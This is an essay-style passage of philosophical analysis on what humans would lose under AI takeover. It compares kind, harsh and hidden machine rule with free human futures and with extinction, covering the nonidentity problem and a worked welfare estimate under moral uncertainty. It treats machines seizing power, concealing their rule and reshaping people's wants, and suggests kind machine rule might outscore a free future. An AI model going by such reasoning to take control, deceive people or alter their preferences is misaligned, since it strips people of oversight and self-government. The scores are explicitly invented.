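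A free future could also go badly. If there is a 70% chance that free people live at 9 and a 30% chance that they fall under a lasting human tyranny and live at 2, the expected score is 6.9. Kind machine rule, at 7, is then slightly better than freedom. If tyranny were much more likely, a takeover by kind machines might be what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. Greaves lists friendly advanced AI among the possible examples. People who are pessimistic about human government should therefore expect to lose less from machine rule, and they may be right.

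Greaves also considers a case, "Secret lock-in", in which most people don't know how bad their situation is. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win, but powerful AI has made the regime permanent, which only its inner circle knows. Greaves thinks the catastrophe is the takeover, and that discovering the truth would only be evidence of it. This seems right about the future's value, since the discovery wouldn't make the regime any more permanent. But the day people learned the truth could be one of the worst of their lives, because they would lose hope.

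### Dystopias that people want

Ord divides lasting dystopias into three types by how many of the people living in them want them. The examples here come from the EA Forum. An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants. In an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. An *enforced* dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or, arguably, North Korea. A *desired* dystopia is one that most people want.

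Harsh machine rule is an enforced dystopia if the machines want it and people don't. A slow loss of control could produce an undesired dystopia, since each firm that replaces its workers may be responding to competition it would rather not face. Kind rule could be a desired dystopia, either because people approve of it by their own standards or because the machines have changed what they want.

It is odd to call a world a dystopia if the people in it like it. The EA Forum's example avoids this problem because society hands over more and more of its activity to uploads or AI agents until no conscious being remains, even if the uploads insist that they are conscious. This would be a disaster on most views, but it doesn't help us judge a world full of contented people.

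Even a hedonist can explain how contented people might have lost something, though. People who live at 7 may want nothing else because they have never experienced life at 9. An Elizabethan merchant with a warm house and a good cook might have been thoroughly satisfied, but he would still have been better off with modern dentistry to treat his toothache. If kind machines stopped research into better antidepressants because the existing ones were good enough, their subjects might be grateful and still lose a great deal, unless a free society would have done no better.

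### The outcome between a good future and extinction

In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Vladimir Nesov separates a good future, which he calls eutopia, from permanent disempowerment and from extinction. He thinks people often mistake disempowerment for one of the other two. Some hear that humanity will lose control and take this to mean everyone will die. Others already feel powerless and are doing fine, so they expect disempowerment to be about as good as eutopia, and much more likely.

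This confusion makes it hard to disagree usefully. If someone argues that AI will kill everyone, an opponent may reply that machines would care about people enough to keep them alive. Nesov points out that many of the same arguments would still show that people were likely to lose control, and the reply doesn't answer those. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe earlier work that deliberately treats the two outcomes as equivalent. It uses the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity survives under an AI whose values everyone today would consider worthless, and it gives this future no value, the same as literal extinction. But the survivors might still have friends and enjoy their dinners, which is worth something to them.

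Nesov's test for a good future is whether biological humans get the resources and freedom to become transhuman, greatly extending their own abilities, with no hard ceiling on how much they can matter in the long run. A world fails this test if the machines let people grow only into ornamental roles, stop them from thinking faster by moving their minds onto a new substrate, or leave them to die of old age against their will. People must be able to direct their own growth, though this may be as hard as achieving world-class success is now. Those who prefer to remain ordinary humans must also have reasonable resources.

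Permanent subjugation can hardly pass this test, because if some people could become as capable as the machines, the machines would eventually be unable to decide what happened to those people. A kind ruler would have to either limit people's growth or give up its power, so the test distinguishes a temporary guardian from a permanent master quite well.

The test measures welfare less well, because it combines losses of very different sizes. Dying at 85 when you could have had another thousand good years is an enormous loss on almost any account. Being unable to run several copies of your mind at once is a loss to people who want to, and perhaps on an objective account that values achievement, but a woman who would rather spend the time with her grandchildren may lose nothing. A kind ruler could cure ageing and forbid everything else on Nesov's list. That world would fail the test, but most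 people in it would keep most of what they wanted from a good future.

Nesov's levels seem to form a ranking, with disempowerment in the middle. Sienicki and Sienicki instead describe several possible endpoints, because survival, a civilisation's capacities and people's influence over their future are different things. Their account is better for thinking about welfare, since disempowerment covers both a comfortable retirement and torture. Extinction varies too. A reader of Nesov's post remembered a poll about a future where everyone now alive lives happily and dies of old age, and nobody has more children. Apart from those who wanted children or cared about humanity's future, it is hard to name anyone who would be worse off. The loss, if there is one, is mainly that future people never come to exist. Machine rule raises the opposite problem, since it may involve people who exist only because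 the machines took over.

### People born under machine rule

If your parents had conceived a few seconds later, a different sperm would probably have reached the egg, and they would have had a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that almost any large change in society therefore changes who is born. A takeover would affect whom people met and when they had children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would never have been born in a free future.

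Suppose Noor is born eighty years after the takeover and has a good life, although the machines can do what they like with her. Without the takeover, she would never have existed. It seems the takeover can't have made her worse off, and if a harm has to make someone worse off, the takeover didn't harm her.

In a more shocking example from Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and sell it at birth to a wealthy man as a slave for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused, any child they had would almost certainly have been a different one. Kavka calls this outrageous, but it is hard to explain why in terms of harm to the child.

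David Boonin accepts that the couple have done nothing wrong. He thinks we recoil because a low quality of life normally means that somebody has made a person worse off, and we forget that nobody has in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that philosophers have kept this difference clearly in mind for decades and still think such choices are wrong.

Others say that an outcome can be worse without being worse *for* anyone. If free people would have lived at a welfare level of 9 and Noor's generation lives at 7, the outcome is worse even though no individual is worse off. This view is sensible, but it gives a reason to object to the takeover without showing that Noor has a complaint. It also causes trouble if we simply add up welfare, because a machine ruler could then breed an enormous population with lives barely worth living and produce a higher total than a smaller free society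 where everyone flourished. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Using average welfare avoids it, but then the birth of a very happy child counts as bad if everyone else is even happier.

A third reply is that the couple violated the child's right not to be born a slave. James Woodward compares this to a ticket agent who refuses to sell a man a seat because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves the man's life, but it still wrongs him. Parfit objects that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. The view also seems to imply that an enslaved couple who have a child they love do wrong, which is hard to accept. In another version, the wrong is exploitation, which the original couple committed and the enslaved couple didn't. This avoids the second objection, but it would hardly apply to machines that gained nothing from the people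 they looked after. Either way, a rights violation that doesn't make life worse belongs with the wrongs of domination, not in the loss formula.

Some philosophers change the definition of harm. Seana Shiffrin says that a gold bar dropped on your head harms you, even if the money makes you glad it fell. Elizabeth Harman counts it as harm to cause someone pain, disease or disability, whether or not they would otherwise have existed. These accounts clearly cover people born under harsh rule. Under kind rule there may be no pain or disease, so the takeover harms Noor only if being ruled is bad in itself, which is what we were trying to find out. Other philosophers say people are harmed if they are made to live below a threshold, such as a normal quality of life. But if machines ruled everyone for centuries, it would be unclear whose lives should count as normal.

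We can also compare groups that fit the same description, even if they contain different people. For example, the generation born in 2150 would be worse off under the machines than the generation born in 2150 in a free world. Parfit saw no familiar moral principle by which such a comparison shows that anybody was wronged. It is still useful for measurement, since it is much like comparing the average person in each world.

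None of these replies is fully satisfying, but the puzzle concerns only the event that brought Noor into existence, not what happens to her afterwards. Kavka's wealthy man could free the child at any time. Each day he doesn't, he makes her worse off than she could be, and the puzzle about her conception doesn't excuse him. Likewise, once Noor exists, the machines can harm her in the ordinary way by keeping control of her, provided she would be better off if they gave it up.

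Her baseline is therefore the life she would have if the machines gave up control, which could be much worse than the free future that never happened. After eighty years without practice, people might govern themselves badly and no longer know how to run a power station. The longer the machines ruled, the less people might gain from release, so the harm of *continuing* to rule could shrink even though the takeover was a terrible mistake. A ruler that had made people helpless could then truthfully tell them that they were better off under its care. We might blame the ruler for their helplessness, and those who grew up under it could reasonably complain that it never taught them to manage without it.

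People alive at the takeover face no such puzzle, because they exist either way and lose things they had, such as a vote that counted or a career in a ministry that has since lost its power. They can compare their lives before and after from memory. Similarly, American slavery obviously harmed the people who were enslaved, but philosophers dispute whether it made their later descendants worse off, since most of them would never have been born without it. If machines ruled for a thousand years, people who had lost a freedom they once had would be a small minority of all the machines' subjects, unless the machines kept them alive.

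### When extinction would be better

Extinction is an awkward baseline because people disagree about how bad it would be. Greaves notes that those who care only about effects on particular people may not mind much if later generations never exist, and that those who give great priority to preventing suffering may not think extinction is bad. She still expects many of them to see a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

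The comparison is simpler for someone alive at the time. Subjugation is worse for her than extinction if the rest of her life under the machines would contain more bad than good. To check this, we can add up her welfare over her remaining years, counting a year as 0 if it is neither worth having nor worth avoiding. We can't use the pollsters' ladder for this, because a life can be quite near the bottom of it and still be well worth living.

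On most views, life under kind rule would easily be worth living. The main exception is a person who would rather die than have a master. On the preference account, especially the version that counts only preferences about one's life as a whole, this preference could outweigh everything the machines provide. But people are poor judges of what they would find unbearable. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed to be worse than death. They admit that these were predictions rather than reports of experience. By contrast, most of the locked-in patients in the French survey rated themselves happy.

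Harsh machine rule could be worse than extinction, since some fates are clearly worse than death. Sotala and Gloor give the example of lengthy torture with no chance of rescue, followed by death. They also point out that some severely ill people choose euthanasia where it is legal, and these people know what their lives are like. But slum-dwellers in one study reported more satisfaction than outsiders expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. However, the study mostly measured satisfaction with life, not how people felt from day to day. Poverty alone is probably not enough to make machine rule worse than extinction for most people, though constant pain or terror might be.

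How the machines took power could also affect people's welfare long afterward. Sotala and Gloor cite research showing that, on average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. If machines killed half of a city and then ruled the other half kindly, the survivors might never get over the deaths, even after they got used to the comforts.

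It is harder to say when subjugation would be worse than extinction for a whole population. Sotala and Gloor start with a simple count, in which a mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy life −1, and no life 0. They call it a *net suffering outcome* if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and a *pan-generational* one if they do so among everyone who will ever live. A classical utilitarian might accept two miserable centuries if they led to a much longer happy period, but would want to avoid a pan-generational outcome no matter what. The people who lived in those two centuries would not benefit from the happy period, so for them it would still have been better if humanity had ended.

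The count also leaves out how intense the suffering is. Suppose machines treat nine people in ten well and torture the tenth. The total is well above zero, but anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer an empty planet. According to an old view found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, happiness is only the absence of suffering. On this view, creating even perfectly contented subjects would be no improvement on an empty planet, and any suffering at all would make things worse. Whichever view is right, nine in ten people are still glad to be alive, and the high average does not help those who are tortured.

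A kind ruler that misjudged what people could bear might at least allow assisted dying for those who found their lives unbearable. A harsh ruler might refuse, and with good enough medicine it could keep people alive in a state worse than death for much longer than any human tyrant has.

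## A worked estimate of the loss

This estimate scores lives from −10 to 10, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it and a negative score is a life worse than death. It assumes that an average free life today scores 6. Nobody has measured any of these scores, and they are useful only for showing which assumptions matter most.

| Case | Hedonism | Preference account (old wants) | Objective account |
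|---|---|---|---|
| Free life today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Harsh rule | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| Kind rule that people know about | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Kind rule that is hidden from them | 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Kind rule that has reshaped what they want | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The hedonist scores for kind rule assume that better medicine makes life more pleasant. If people know that machines are in charge, unease slightly outweighs this benefit. If the machines also alter people's minds, the machines can lift people's mood directly.

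On the preference account, people lose their say under all three forms of kind rule. Hidden rule scores slightly higher than known rule because people want a say more once they learn the truth, and in this estimate that effect outweighs their wish not to be deceived. Rule with reshaped wants scores 2 because people's earlier selves would have disliked much of what they now enjoy.

The objective account can use a list of goods like the one in *The Elements of Well-Being*: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Kind rulers leave friendship alone and may add pleasure, but they reduce autonomy. If they hide their rule, they also deprive people of important knowledge, and if they alter people's minds, they reduce autonomy much further.

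### Averaging the three accounts

Someone unsure which account is right can weight each account's score by how confident they are, from 0 to 1, that it is true. This estimate uses weights of 0.3 for hedonism, 0.4 for the preference account and 0.3 for the objective account. Known kind rule then scores 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.75, which is 2.25 below a free life. The table shows the loss per person per year, with gains as negative numbers.

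| Case | Hedonism | Preference | Objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rule | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Known kind rule | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Hidden kind rule | −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Reshaped wants, judged by the old wants | −2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Reshaped wants, judged by the new wants | −2 | −2 | 5 | 0.1 |

Under harsh rule, the loss is between 10 and 11 whatever the weights. The result depends almost entirely on how badly the machines treat people.

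The loss under known kind rule depends mainly on one's credence in hedonism. It would be 0.5 for someone certain of hedonism and 3 for someone certain that hedonism is false.

Under hidden kind rule, the main question is whether unfelt harm counts. A hedonist sees a gain of 1. If the other two accounts keep their relative weights, the average loss disappears only when credence in hedonism reaches about 75%. Hidden rule comes out half a point better than known rule, but if people care more about not being deceived, so that hidden rule scores 2 instead of 3.5 on the preference account, its weighted loss rises to 2.35 and known rule becomes slightly better.

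When people's wants have been reshaped, the estimated loss depends almost entirely on whether it is judged by their original wants or their new ones. Using the new wants raises the preference score from 2 to 8, which cuts the weighted loss from 2.5 to 0.1, and only the objective account still shows a loss.

### Why use an average?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this kind of averaging for people who have to act without knowing which moral theory is true. They argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit couldn't have been different, but if you haven't worked it out, it makes sense to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. Similarly, one account of welfare may be necessarily true, but we can still be unsure which one.

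One alternative is to follow whichever theory you think is most likely. Here that is the preference account, so hidden kind rule would be a loss of 2.5. But suppose you split the preference account into a version that counts actual wants and one that counts informed wants, with a credence of 0.2 in each. Hedonism and the objective account would then tie for first place, and one implies a gain of 1 while the other implies a loss of 3.5. The answer would change even though nobody's confidence in any theory had changed. MacAskill and colleagues raise the same problem using two slightly different forms of utilitarianism.

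Another method is to adopt the verdict most likely to be right. In the last row of the table, accounts with 70% of the credence show a gain, so this method would count reshaping as an improvement. But they show a gain of only 2, and the remaining account shows a loss of 5. MacAskill and colleagues reject the method because it ignores how much is at stake on each view.

None of the three accounts gives the weighted loss of 2.25 for known kind rule. If the objective account is true, for example, people lose 3. The average is therefore better as a guide to how much an uncertain person should give up to avoid machine rule than as a description of anybody's life.

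### Can rival accounts share a scale?

An average makes sense only if a point is worth the same on each account, and critics doubt that it can be. If a middling life is exactly as good as a coin toss between a good life and a bad one on some theory, then its value on that theory is halfway between theirs. Such comparisons fix the relative sizes of the gaps between lives, but not the unit for measuring them. Doubling every objective score would change none of the objective account's judgements about lives or gambles, but it would raise the weighted loss from hidden kind rule from 1.75 to 2.8.

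The estimate sets its unit by assuming that a neutral life scores 0 and a free life today scores 6 on all three accounts, though the accounts don't require this assumption.

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. We can apply his rule to a free life and the four reference cases, judging the case of reshaped wants by people's old wants. The weighted loss is then 95% of the gap between best and worst for harsh rule, 25% for reshaped wants, 21% for known kind rule and 17% for hidden kind rule. The cases rank in the same order as before.

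MacAskill and colleagues agree with Andrew Sepielli that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. For theories with no common unit, they prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread. Applying this to only five lives is cruder than they intend, but it gives the same ranking. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on giving every free life a 6, though it still depends on the invented scores.

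They also think some theories have a natural common unit. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter can agree on how much it matters to save a human life. Similarly, a hedonist and someone with a longer list of goods could agree on how bad an hour of toothache is. But a free life couldn't then score 6 on both accounts, because the longer list adds friendship, knowledge and autonomy to the same pleasures. The loss from machine rule would depend on how much these extra goods are worth.

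If they are worth a huge amount, they dominate the calculation. Brian Hedden compares two versions of utilitarianism, one based on total happiness and the other on average happiness. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. With one natural choice of unit, weighting the theories by credence favours the policy unless you are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters. Similarly, 1% credence in a view on which each person loses 1,000 points a year under subjugation would add 10 points to the weighted loss. Krook's claim that no reward could make up for lost autonomy would have an even more extreme effect.

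### Tortured Tim

A thought experiment suggests that the extra goods can outweigh only so much pain. In Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, which is about comparing the welfare of humans and other animals, the philosopher Bob Fischer imagines a man called Tortured Tim. Tim has friends, love, knowledge and practical skills, but he is in extraordinarily intense physical pain. Fischer finds it highly implausible that these goods make Tim's life good overall while the torture lasts. If they did, it would be rational for Tim to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner.

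Suppose pleasure and pain alone can put a person's welfare anywhere from −10 to 10, and Tim is at −10. If his welfare is still below 0 after counting his other goods, those goods add less than 10 in total. The best possible life then scores less than 20, so including these goods makes the full range of welfare less than 1.5 times as wide as a hedonist thinks it is.

Fischer considers two reasons why this limit might be too low. Torture may destroy some of Tim's goods, such as his ability to run his own life. If it destroys half of them and the rest are worth 10, a full set could be worth 20, and the range could be twice as wide. There may also be objective bads, such as the violation involved in torture. If these are as large as the goods, the range could be three times as wide. Fischer thinks even these figures are generous, because Tim's life still seems very bad, not close to neutral.

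Tim's case supports a low score for harsh rule, since friendship between prisoners wouldn't make constant agony worth living through. It also limits the loss from kind rule. If all the extra goods are worth 10 points, and hidden rulers destroy half of that value while adding 1 point of pleasure, people lose 4 points on the objective account, close to the 3.5 in the table. If the extra goods are worth 20, people lose 9. The weighted average loss is then 1.9 or 3.4, far below the 10.4 for harsh rule.

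This argument relies on Fischer's assumption that the best possible experience is as good as the worst is bad. If the worst pain is at −30 and the greatest pleasure is only at 10, the extra goods could be worth 29 points and still leave Tim below zero. We would then learn from his case that torture is terrible, but very little about what a comfortable person loses along with her freedom.

Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, uses similar cases to argue for hedonism. It seems plausible that a life with enough pain and no pleasure can be only so good, no matter how much friendship and knowledge it contains. Hedonism explains this easily, but people who think things besides pleasure are good for us struggle to explain it. They could say that the limit applies only above a certain amount of pain, but then slightly more pain could cancel an enormous benefit. Or they could say that other goods add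 less and less as they accumulate, but then huge differences in those goods barely matter. In one of Pummer's examples, 500 units of other goods add 999.99 points to a life, while 20 million units add 999.999.

The second option seems acceptable for estimating the loss from machine rule. Pummer's problem arises for possible beings with unlimited amounts of knowledge and friendship, and nobody comes close to that in an eighty-year life. Pummer also notes that several philosophers, including Ruth Chang and Larry Temkin, have challenged the idea that we can measure goodness along a single number line. If they are right, estimates like this one are at best rough.

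### The blissful captive

Tim's opposite is a captive whom machines keep in constant bliss, but who has no friends or freedom and doesn't know where she is. If her life is still good for her overall, the pleasure outweighs everything bad about it. That would limit how bad the objective bads of captivity can be, just as Tim's case limits how much objective goods can be worth.

But people are probably less confident about the captive than about Tim. It seems more obvious that agony spoils a life with friends and freedom than that bliss makes up for lacking them. Most students in Weijers's experiment refused to plug into the experience machine, though someone can refuse without thinking that a life inside would be worse than no life at all.

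The captive may have lost a great deal even if her life is above zero. At a score of 1, she is 5 points below a free life today. People with reshaped wants also score 1 on the objective account, though a hedonist would give them 8. The captive's case is a reason to think contented subjugation is better than non-existence, but it doesn't show that the loss is small.

Pummer mentions the principle that a life with no fulfilled wants and enough frustrated ones can be only so good, however pleasant it is. This could support a harsher verdict, but he suspects that arguments built on this kind of principle will struggle to match the strength of the one about pain. Even if some succeed, he thinks hedonism might still do better than other simple theories, because people agree more widely that pleasure is good and pain is bad than about anything else on the list. If the machines had altered a captive's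 mind, most of her new wants would be fulfilled, so the principle also wouldn't apply to her unless we judged her life by her old ones.

### If the kindness ends

The scores for kind rule assume that it stays kind. Suppose instead that hidden kind rule has a 1% chance each year of turning into harsh rule for good. The chance that it is still kind in year *t* is 0.99ᵗ, so the average share of the first century that is kind is

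**(0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 100 ≈ 0.63**

On average, the other 37% of the century is harsh. The chance that the machines turn harsh at some point in the century is 63%, but the harsh share is smaller because a late turn leaves few harsh years. The average hedonic score falls from 7 to 0.63 × 7 + 0.37 × (−4), or about 3. On the hedonist account, the gain of 1 from hidden rule becomes a loss of about 3. Averaged over all three accounts, the loss rises from 1.75 to about 5.

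This gives a hedonist a strong reason to care about unused power. In the island example, the machine's unused power seemed to do almost no harm in itself, but that machine was certain to stay kind. A yearly risk of only about 0.2% that a machine stops being kind would wipe out the hedonist's gain over the first century.

The 1% annual risk is invented, and the risk may not stay constant. Eighty years of kindness would be some evidence that the machines are reliably kind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they will never turn harsh and a 50% chance that they have a 2% risk of doing so each year. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the harsh share of the century falls from 37% to 29%, and the hedonic average is 3.8.

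Free societies can also turn into tyrannies. If a free society had the same 1% yearly chance of permanently falling to something as bad as harsh machine rule, its hedonic average over the century would be about 2.3, and hidden but kind machine rule would again be slightly better. The comparison therefore depends on how much more likely the machines are to turn cruel than a free society is to become a tyranny. People in a free society can at least notice a bad government and try to remove it.

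### A better free future, or nobody at all

A free life today scores 6, but a free future with equally good technology might score 9. Against that baseline, hidden kind rule that stays kind would be a loss on all three accounts: 2 on the hedonist account, 5.5 on the preference account and 6.5 on the objective account. The weighted loss is 4.75, compared with 1.75 when the baseline is life today.

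Compared with non-existence, set at 0, hidden kind rule is a gain of 7, 3.5 or 2.5 on the three accounts, with a weighted average of 4.25. The accounts disagree about whether it is a gain or a loss only when the baseline is life today.

With the 1% yearly risk, the weighted score for hidden rule averages about 1 over the first century, which is 8 points below the free future but slightly better than non-existence. Over the first two centuries, the average is about −0.7, so on these numbers the period as a whole would be worse than one with no people in it, even though people who died before the machines turned cruel would have had good lives.
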